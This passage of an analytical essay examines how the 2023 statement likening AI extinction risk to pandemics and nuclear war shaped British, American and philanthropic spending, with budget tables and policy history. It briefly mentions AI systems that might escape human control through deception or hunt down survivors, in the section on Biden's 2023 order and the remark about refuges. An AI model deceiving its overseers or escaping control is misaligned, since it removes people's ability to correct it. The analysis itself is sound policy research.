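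But the probabilities in the calculation still come from Ord, and the 0.1-point reduction from Shulman and Thornley themselves. Citizens can't supply those numbers by voting, so it makes sense to ask experts for them. It also makes sense to ask the public how much worse extinction is than the death of five billion people, because experts have no special authority on that question. In one survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged extinction to be uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23 to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted them to consider long-term consequences. A citizens' assembly that had time to discuss the question would therefore be a better guide than a quick poll.

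### Measures that serve several hazards at once

A funder who ranks hazards and then picks the best project for each can miss a project that helps with two. In the first example, the best AI project removes 0.01 points of risk and the best pandemic project removes 0.03. Suppose a third project, also costing $100 million, removes 0.008 points of AI risk and a separate 0.024 points of pandemic risk. It comes second on both lists, but it removes 0.032 points in total, more than either of the top projects.

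If one policy would prevent several hazards, Martin and Pindyck treat them as a single hazard. For example, if the same policy would stop both nuclear and biological terrorism, they combine the two into one threat whose frequency is the sum of the two. In their two-catastrophe case, a policy that prevented both for 35 per cent of consumption would give a welfare of −3.08, better than the −4.62 from preventing only one. The policy would be worth adopting at any cost up to 60 per cent of consumption.

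Several existing proposals would reduce more than one of these risks. Screening orders of synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a pathogen, with or without an AI's help. Monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar genetic material could detect an outbreak whether it began in an animal market, a laboratory or a terrorist attack. Shulman and Thornley also recommend that governments commit to keeping AI out of the systems that command nuclear weapons. This would reduce nuclear risk and remove one way a faulty AI system could do enormous harm. Such a commitment costs very little compared with vaccines or laboratories, but its value depends on whether rival states keep the same promise, which would be hard to verify.

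Refuges could shelter people from a pandemic or a nuclear winter, and even a small group of survivors might eventually rebuild. But refuges would save few of the people alive today, so they do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test. They would also be much less useful against an AI system that was trying to find the survivors.

Preventing a nuclear war might reduce the other risks too, since a damaged and divided world would be less able to control pathogens or AI. But a defence against one hazard can create another. Thorstad notes that Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because the same technology could steer one towards the Earth, and the risk of misuse may be greater than the natural risk.

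## What governments did with the comparison after 2023

Britain and the United States both set up public bodies for AI safety after 2023, while politicians in both countries were comparing AI with older dangers. That timing doesn't show that the comparison caused the spending, but four questions help to judge whether it did.

1. Did officials use the comparison when they explained a decision?
2. Did money or legal powers follow?
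3. Did the new money go to the hazards in the order that a ranking implies?
4. Would something else explain the decision as well, such as the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, rivalry between states, or the wish to build a national AI industry?

The first two conditions are easy to satisfy, because politicians quote whatever supports a plan they already have. For the third, changes in spending matter more than totals, because states had funded vaccines and arms inspectors for decades before anyone asked them to fund AI testing. Dates help with the fourth, because a decision ministers made before 30 May 2023 can't have resulted from the statement published that day.

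### Britain: the taskforce, the summit and the institute

The clearest official use of the comparison came on 26 October 2023, when the British prime minister read the statement aloud at the Royal Society in London. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act even if the risk was unlikely, especially when AI's own developers were warning of it. His argument puts AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war without ranking the three. The Independent used the stronger reading, that the risks are similar in scale, in its headline *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics*.

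Sunak said the £100 million his government had put into an AI taskforce was more than any other country had spent on AI safety. But ministers had announced the money on 24 April 2023, five weeks before the statement. They presented it largely as a way for Britain to develop and adopt its own AI models safely, and modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines. Industrial policy and the release of ChatGPT explain the £100 million better than the statement does.

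The case for influence is stronger for the government's next steps. On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint account listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. All three men signed the statement six days later. On 7 June the government announced that it would host an international summit on AI safety, and in the October speech Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute, a state body to test new models. The argument that AI could threaten humanity probably helped bring about both, although the May meeting suggests that the company heads had made it to Sunak in person before they signed the statement.

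Sunak's other reasons were that AI companies shouldn't be left to assess their own work, that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that a country which led on safety would attract jobs and investment. In the same speech he mentioned almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and a further £100 million for AI in medicine. His government was spending as much on medical AI as on the safety taskforce, and 25 times as much on quantum computing.

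At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories didn't mention extinction or compare AI with other hazards. Sunak had also proposed an international panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rather than on any institution for pandemics or nuclear weapons.

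### Britain after the change of name

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sunak had promised it would examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the institute's new £5 million grant programme offered up to £200,000 a project for research on subjects such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, and officials hoped this would build public confidence and speed up adoption.

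The institute's funding stayed roughly level in cash terms. The science department that houses it budgeted £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, and described this as enough to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). With 2 per cent inflation, the final year's £60 million would buy about 6 per cent less than the first £60 million. The four-year total of £240 million is 0.4 per cent of the department's research budget, and about a sixth of what the Met Office, the national weather service, will get from the same source.

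That £240 million came out of a £2 billion settlement for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for economic growth, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The settlement also funded a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity for AI research and up to £500 million for a unit to back British AI. Over the same four years, the country's main research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI, according to the UK government. Judging by these budgets alone, Britain seemed to want mainly to build an AI industry, with some testing alongside it.

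The institute's largest funding increase came in October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, announced an extra £120 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists the increase with three other security measures.

- £165 million goes to a National AI Biosecurity Initiative. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.
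- £70 million goes to a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical computer systems.
- £60 million goes to a "cyber shield" that will use AI agents for defence.

The four measures total £415 million, of which the institute gets 29 per cent. Healey defended them on economic and defensive grounds, arguing that people won't adopt AI, and firms won't profit from it, unless infrastructure and public services can withstand cyber and biological attacks. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the money to more recent events, including security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The government doesn't seem to have needed a hazard ranking to justify the funding.

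In Britain, the comparison passes the first two parts of the test, because a prime minister used it and an institute followed. On the third, AI safety and biosecurity both gained, which is roughly what someone who trusted the top two rows of Ord's table would want. But the Treasury paired them because AI might help people make pathogens, and that reason holds at almost any level of extinction risk. The comparison does badly on the fourth part, because the first funding came too early and the latest funding has a better explanation.

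### The United States: an order and its revocation

American senators were comparing AI with nuclear weapons before the statement came out. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb, and Sam Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable systems. In July, Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out large biological attacks.

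On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to share safety test results for their largest models with the government. The models covered included any that could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or that could escape human control through deception. The order also told agencies to draw up standards for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. It did not mention extinction, and it mostly treated AI as something that makes older hazards worse rather than as a separate hazard.

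A president's motives are hard to determine. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI.

President Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, fifteen months after Biden had justified it by pointing to the risk from weapons. According to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), Trump counted the reporting requirement among Biden's most "radical practices" and believed it threatened to slow innovation and hand the lead in AI to China.

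### A small institute

The American AI Safety Institute opened in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, puts the center's funding for the two previous years at the same level. The British institute's £60 million is about eight times as much, though the British economy is roughly an eighth the size of the American one.

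Some of NIST's wider AI work also bears on safety. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), sent to the appropriations committees, counts $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the $10 million. For fiscal 2026, the administration requested $831.9 million for NIST as a whole, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025), but Congress appropriated $1.85 billion.

In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously to write the centre into law with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that figure insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure but didn't want the question to endanger the bill. The figure stayed at $20 million partly because no one can say what a given sum would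 achieve, which also makes AI hard to rank against other risks.

The centre's own priorities have little to do with comparing hazards. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* likewise introduces AI research at NIST as a contribution to American competitiveness.

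### The June 2026 order and the controls that followed

The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, made the largest expansion of federal power over AI. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, describes two steps. National security agencies first build a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyber operations. They then design a framework through which a developer may volunteer an unreleased model to find out whether it qualifies for review.

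Officials were soon controlling releases in practice. In mid-June the government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, and the company withdrew it from everyone until the start of July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted customers. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration, and warns that such limits could help Chinese competitors.

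Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both describe this as de facto licensing, though the two groups agree on little else. The administration finished the framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the approach a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in particular companies without clear rules.

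The 2023 statement doesn't explain why these powers exist, though its signatories might welcome them. The benchmark measures cyber capability, and Brennan Center (2026) describes the whole order as an attempt to oversee cybersecurity risks, an account that includes neither extinction nor pandemics. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests a less flattering explanation, that the model didn't frighten officials much and the ban continued the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to military use of its models. That can't be the full explanation, since OpenAI had no such quarrel and officials restricted its model two weeks later.

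By this test, the result in the United States was almost the opposite of Britain's. Officials gained real powers over AI but very little money, and they justified those powers without comparing AI to pandemics or nuclear war.

### The unfinished part of the 2022 law

In December 2022, five months before the statement, Congress grouped pandemics and nuclear war with other catastrophic risks in one law. In *Senate Report 117-254*, a U.S. Senate committee explained that its 2022 bill would create an interagency body to identify every risk that could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization". The enacted version gives this task to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The law directs them to consult experts on pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and "emerging technologies", but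 doesn't mention AI separately. RAND's 2024 assessment met the law's first requirement.

The later ones concern what the government would do in a catastrophe. U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* sets them out in order.

1. The Secretary adds an annex to the federal emergency plans, with a strategy for meeting the population's basic needs. No deadline applies.
2. FEMA's head leads an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex.
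3. The Secretary reports to Congress within a year of the exercise. The Secretary also owes Congress recommendations on how to prepare, which may go into the same report.

Planners must assume that power, water, transport and health care have failed, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are busy fighting someone else. A plan built on these assumptions would suit a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic, but it would be much less useful against an AI system that people had lost control of.

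No annex, exercise or report under these provisions appears to be public. Because the first step has no deadline, the deadlines for the other two may never start to run. FEMA took part in a National Level Exercise that began in April 2026, but Legis1 describes it as a test of coordination among federal, state and private partners, and nothing links it to the annex. Legis1 also reports, citing the Congressional Research Service, that the government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises.

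FEMA is also poorly placed to write the strategy. It rescinded its strategic plan in 2025, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency had cut staff without analysing what workforce it needed. The law shows how little a shared list of hazards achieves by itself, since Congress obtained an assessment but there is no sign that it changed a budget.

### What the two governments spend

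The table compares public spending on the three hazards. The AI figures are those given above. The American pandemic and nuclear figures are Congress's appropriations for fiscal 2024, rounded, and the British ones come from the government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy and the Ministry of Defence's ten-year equipment plan. Nuclear forces have their own rows because most people wouldn't count a new warhead as reducing nuclear risk, although supporters of deterrence believe that these forces prevent war.

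| Purpose | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI safety | £66 million | 2025/26 | AI Security Institute |
| UK: pandemic preparedness | about £1.5 billion a year | 2023 | All biological security, including animal and plant disease |
| UK: nuclear risk reduction | no single budget line | | Arms control, safeguards and non-proliferation, spread over several departments |
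| UK: nuclear forces | more than £10 billion a year | average, 2023 to 2033 | Submarines, warheads and support |
| US: AI safety | up to $10 million | fiscal 2026 | CAISI only |
| US: pandemic preparedness | about $2.8 billion | fiscal 2024 | Development and purchase of medical countermeasures, and the national stockpile |
| US: nuclear risk reduction | about $2.6 billion | fiscal 2024 | Energy Department's non-proliferation programme |
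| US: nuclear forces | about $19 billion | fiscal 2024 | Warheads only; missiles, bombers and submarines cost more again |

The rows aren't fully comparable. The American pandemic figure leaves out most of the work of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and includes some countermeasures for anthrax or radiation. The AI rows omit university grants and any spending by intelligence agencies. Money is also a poor measure of nuclear risk reduction, because a treaty costs very little and may do more than any programme in the table. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

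Even with generous allowances, the United States spends hundreds of times as much on each of the older hazards as on its AI centre. The gap isn't necessarily a mistake, because vaccines and inspections are expensive and testing software is comparatively cheap. Shulman and Thornley's package, which starts from Ord's probabilities, gives pandemic defences about 30 times as much as AI safety. But it also adds up to $1 billion a year for AI, a hundred times the centre's budget and ten times the amount Obernolte withdrew. Britain's ratio of pandemic to AI spending is about 23 to 1, close to the package's. This is weak evidence that the comparison influenced British spending, because the pandemic figure includes diseases of cattle and trees.

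The United States and Britain have cut pandemic budgets, which no hazard ranking would justify. The Trump administration cut staff and funding at the CDC and FEMA in its first year, according to Eos' *The State of the Science 1 Year On*. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, or almost fifty times CAISI's annual budget. Britain cut its foreign aid to pay for defence and in 2025 ended the Fleming Fund, which had helped poorer countries track drug-resistant infections. This money doesn't seem to have gone to AI safety. Suspicion of mRNA vaccines and pressure on aid budgets are enough to explain the cuts, and AI safety received far too little to account for them.

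### Whether extinction headlines crowd out other worries

Many critics of the 2023 statement feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harm that AI was already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They registered their predictions in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society, or described its benefits, then rated how much various risks worried them.

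The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In every condition, participants worried much more about these immediate harms than about extinction. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large distraction effect would very likely have shown up.

This is good evidence of how a headline affects a reader's worries over a few minutes. Governments, however, have limited budgets and legislative time, so one risk can crowd out another even if people can worry about both. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The British institute did drop bias from its work in 2025, which fits the worry about crowding out. But ministers gave security as the reason, so the case doesn't fit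 the claim that a focus on extinction is to blame.

The experiments also didn't test the comparison itself. A fair test would show one group a warning about AI alone, show another group the same warning with pandemics and nuclear war added, and ask both to divide a budget. Without such a test, nobody knows whether the statement's mention of pandemics and nuclear war had any effect.

People can become more concerned about a risk without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't connect extinction to their own lives. In their tests, campaign messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raised concern more. Campaigners need effective messages,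 so they have a reason to report failures honestly.

Americans are nonetheless worried about AI in 2026. AP-NORC (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, included in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026), 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Neither result shows how people would rank AI against pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may still want the next billion dollars to go to hospitals. It is also impossible to tell how much of the concern comes from the one-sentence statement of 2023, because three years of chatbots, lawsuits and security incidents have followed it.

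### Whether the comparison served the AI companies

Some people have suspected since the statement came out that talk of extinction is good for AI companies. Investors may find a company more attractive if they believe its product is powerful enough that it might end the world, and large firms would find it easier than small ones to satisfy a licensing system. Benthall noted in September 2026 that the subject had returned to the news just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. He supports AI regulation and admits that he may benefit from the fear himself.

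His better argument is about where the money should go. In the usual stories, an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon does the killing, and AI only makes it cheaper or more likely. If such a virus is possible, somebody may make it a little later without AI. He argues that anyone serious about the danger should therefore be alarmed about underinvestment in epidemiology and nuclear disarmament, and he finds it odd that the alarm is all about AI. He adds that virologists and nuclear specialists, not people who test language models, have the facts that would settle the matter.

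Other critics deny the premise. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) challenges each step in the argument that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment. If any step fails, the comparison with nuclear war loses much of its basis, although the risk of people misusing AI would remain.

The companies' conduct doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge, that they warned of extinction in order to obtain regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, even though its chief executive had signed the statement. Google and Meta opposed it too, while Anthropic said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The episode does support a more modest criticism, that signing the statement was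 easy and committed nobody to anything. The June 2026 controls then cost Anthropic weeks of sales of its newest model, which counts against the idea that the warnings were marketing.

Motives also don't determine whether the warning is true. Hinton had left Google by the time he signed, and Bengio is an academic. Benthall himself accepts that these worries long predate the share sales and helped inspire the companies' founders. One reply to his point about viruses is that "a little later" could matter a great deal if the extra years allow time to build the surveillance and vaccines he wants. He also concedes that an AI that seeks to dominate people is a separate danger, and he would respond to it by putting more money into the social sciences and the study of complex systems.

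The British budget of October 2026 partly met his request on pathogens. Its £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures will be useful whether or not AI helped design a virus. The new biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice its public funding. The credits will make the laboratory, which is meant to defend against AI-enabled threats, a regular user of the companies' products, and they cost the companies less than their face value.

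## What philanthropic funders did with the comparison after 2023

In 2025, the private funder Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety, about 35 times the annual budget of the American government's AI centre. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until that November, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. All the foundations that work on nuclear risk together spend far less than it committed to AI safety. The funders mostly gave reasons other than Ord's table for this gap, though it appears to match his ranking of the risks.

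### Who gave what

The AI and biosecurity totals below come from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the technical research figures come from its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The MacArthur Foundation was for decades one of the largest funders of nuclear work, and *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) gives the foundation's planned spending for its last two years in the field. Carnegie Corporation of New York organised a consortium of nuclear funders and described it in *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) and *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026).

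Three other funders work on more than one hazard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a small fund for all catastrophic risks and reports on it in the *GCR Fund Impact Report*. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced its plans in March 2026 through its chair, Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*.

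| Funder | What the figure includes | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI: technical safety research, security, and building the field | – | – | $168m | $351m | over $1bn expected |
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety research alone (part of the row above) | – | – | $46m | $157m | – |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | – | – | $30m | $65m | over $150m by about September |
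| Survival and Flourishing Fund | AI | – | – | – | about $29m | – |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Biosecurity | – | – | – | about $2m | – |
| MacArthur Foundation | Nuclear risk | about $10m | about $10m | none | none | none |
| Nuclear consortium | Nuclear risk | – | – | – | up to $10.2m pledged | $5.4m granted in January |
| Founders Pledge fund | Nuclear, biological and AI risk together | – | – | – | $1.7m | – |
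| OpenAI Foundation | Health, jobs, "AI resilience" and community programmes | – | – | – | – | at least $1bn over a year |

A dash marks a year without a comparable figure. For 2022 and 2023, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) gives only the direction of change. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, wrote that its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 but hadn't increased much in 2023, the year the comparison became famous.

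Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants both roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. That ratio should have risen if its staff had come to see AI as a greater danger relative to pandemics.

### Why Open Philanthropy passed over nuclear war

Open Philanthropy chose its hazards in 2014 and 2015, long before the one-sentence statement. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014), Berger set aside most natural hazards because they seemed less dangerous. For example, astronomers had already tracked 93 per cent of the asteroids big enough to threaten a global catastrophe, which left a risk of about 1 in 100,000 over the next century. Here hazards were ranked by danger, and the ranking ruled out some areas for funding.

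Berger thought nuclear weapons could do as much extreme harm as anything on his list, but he passed over them because foundations were already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on them, which made the field more "crowded". Climate change was the only other hazard he knew of on which foundations spent even $10 million. That left biosecurity, research on geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and AI, in that order. He expected to spend the least on AI, because most AI researchers didn't seem worried about it. His colleague Holden Karnofsky added a note disagreeing.

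A year later Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first, partly because its staff thought it the most threatening risk on the list, with the possible exception of AI, and partly because it suited a full-time specialist. AI had become a more attractive cause after a conference where a wide range of experts agreed that its risks deserved research. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for that research, so Open Philanthropy couldn't tell how much more funding it could usefully add.

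Someone who repeated the 2014 exercise today would find AI more crowded than nuclear work, so the argument from crowding now counts against prioritizing AI. Coefficient alone expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026, while foundations' nuclear spending is still in the tens of millions at most.

When Berger assessed biosecurity, he counted private money separately from the roughly $5 billion a year that the American government was spending, arguing that private money might influence how governments spent theirs. The same argument applies to nuclear policy, so a defender of the original choice could count government money there only by using a different standard. Foundations' nuclear grants averaged $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020, less than 2 per cent of what the US Energy Department spends on non-proliferation.

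### The decision to spend more on catastrophic risks

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy began to reconsider how it divided money between catastrophic risks and global health. It didn't reconsider its priorities among AI, pandemics and nuclear war. After the review, it planned to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over several years, if good enough projects existed, and to cut grants to health charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to $100 million a year. Berger gave mainly financial reasons for the change.

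The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, ending the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of AI safety and pandemic prevention. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Its loss more than halved the money Berger expected the field to have. If returns are logarithmic, that more than doubled the value of the next dollar.

Open Philanthropy's assets had also fallen by about half during 2022, mostly because Meta's share price dropped, and then recovered half of the loss. A funder with less money has to raise its minimum standard for grants, and Berger thought this should reduce global health funding more than funding for catastrophic risks. For example, if every health grant did between 95 and 105 units of good per dollar, while grants for catastrophic risks did anywhere from 10 to 1,000, raising the minimum from 95 to 110 would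 eliminate all the health grants but only a few of the others.

His remarks about AI are the only ones that address the size of the risk. Rapid progress in AI had led him to expect it to change the world more than he had thought, which made bad outcomes more important to avoid. New laws and state institutes also made the problem look more tractable. Journalists and politicians no longer neglected the subject, but few other philanthropists were paying for work on it.

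The 2023 statement can't have started a review that began five months earlier. Open Philanthropy had at least some influence on the statement, because it was already funding the Center for AI Safety, which published it. Berger counted the statement's worldwide headlines among the results of his organisation's early commitment to AI safety.

### From $168 million to $1 billion

The plan took two years to affect grants. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) wrote that spending on technical safety research in 2024, roughly $50 million, had been too slow. He blamed a failed search for a senior specialist and disappointment with earlier research. He also admitted that his team had been slow to notice that better AI models let researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems instead of arguing about hypothetical ones. Spending on technical research more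 than tripled the next year.

In March 2026, Berger warned in his letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. But by about September, Coefficient Giving was on course to nearly triple its AI giving, and had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave two main reasons for the urgency: AI capable of transforming the world might arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donors might soon appear, so organisations needed to start growing now to use those donors' money well.

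Neither reason depends on whether AI is more dangerous than a pandemic. A belief in short timelines implies that money for AI safety will be worth less later, whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20. Coefficient is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, so part of the growth reflects a larger overall budget.

Staff time, not money, is now its main constraint. It has responded by making bigger grants and deciding faster. The grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. At that speed, a grantmaker is mostly judging whether particular people will do good work. An estimate of the risk from AI can justify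 the programme but doesn't help much in choosing between research groups.

### What the donors want

Coefficient recommends grants, and the donors decide. Berger wrote in 2024 that Moskovitz and Tuna had become more involved and that their views would now influence some decisions that staff would once have made alone. Other donors supplied about 15 per cent of the money in 2024 and roughly a fifth, more than $200 million, in 2025. Many of them give to one cause and wouldn't let Coefficient move the money to another. Berger therefore cautioned in his 2025 review against treating the overall split between causes as the leadership's free choice.

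The grants database generally leaves out these other donors, which makes outside tallies unreliable. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) added up the public databases of several funders linked to effective altruism and at first found a steady decline since 2022. Readers pointed out that grants were missing, perhaps accounting for as much as half of Open Philanthropy's 2025 spending on catastrophic risks. The decline disappeared with better figures, and the author withdrew some of the original conclusions.

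### How nuclear funding shrank

The MacArthur Foundation began funding nuclear work in 1984 and made nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, according to its *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*. In February 2021 it told its grantees that it would stop. Its programme staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, wrote that they "did not see a line of sight" to achieving the programme's ambitious goals in the time set for it. They were judging tractability, and didn't mention AI or suggest that nuclear war had become less likely.

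Toma, who ran a network of peace and security funders, calculated that MacArthur had supplied about $15 million of the $47 million a year that private donors gave. MacArthur was also the main funder of several organisations with few other backers. She expected a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain" just as the danger was growing, with Russia threatening to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security was in the most trouble of the fields MacArthur was leaving because it had so few funders.

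The decline in nuclear funding had started earlier. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, lists totals from the Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of grants, that fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $49.8 million in 2019, $33.5 million in 2020 and $27.2 million in 2021. Funders often report late, so the last figures may be too low, and a few large grants could explain the 2018 peak. But other funders had left before MacArthur. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, called MacArthur's exit "the latest in a sad progression" and pointed out that the foundation's assets had been growing.

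Some of the funders who stepped in rank hazards professionally. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors interested in catastrophic risks, hired Carnegie's former nuclear programme officer and planned to give about $10 million a year. Toma thought this would leave a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023. But Carnegie reported in 2025 that support for research and training new experts had dwindled, and that it was now the largest private funder in the field.

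Carnegie Corporation of New York's consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peace foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor received nearly 500 applications in its first round and funded 12 of them. Longview helped pay for ten of the 12, and Founders Pledge helped pay for another. The projects include a model of the effects of nuclear war and a study of how to verify that nobody has put nuclear weapons in space. A second round opened in April 2026, according to Carnegie's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026), and applicants had to show that their work could plausibly reduce risk.

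These sums are small compared with the AI grants. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million, about as much as Carnegie has spent on nuclear security since 1983 through more than 600 grants, before adjusting for inflation.

### Whether AI drew the money away

The dates rule out the simplest version of the charge that funders moved nuclear money into AI. MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the recorded fall in nuclear funding also came before ChatGPT. Coefficient had no nuclear program to draw from, because it had never made nuclear risk one of its main areas. MacArthur did later fund work on the other hazards. In 2025 it awarded $100 million to Sentinel, an outbreak surveillance project (Klemin 2025, *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*), and helped start Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition on AI's effects on work, education and democracy.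 But Sentinel won an open competition, and both decisions came four years after MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field.

AI may still have drawn away money that would otherwise have replaced MacArthur's. A donor who grew rich in the 2020s and worried about catastrophe would meet far more people asking for AI grants than for nuclear ones. Nobody can count donations that never happened, but the smaller research groups give some indication. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* asked whether AI had taken money from other catastrophic risks. The reply, based on Open Philanthropy's grants, was that the other areas had received about as much as before. Another reader found this hard to reconcile with what was happening to the organisations. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a nuclear winter, had cut its staff drastically, and research centres on catastrophic risk in Cambridge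 and elsewhere had shrunk. Both readings could be right, because the reply covered only Open Philanthropy, and FTX's money had vanished.

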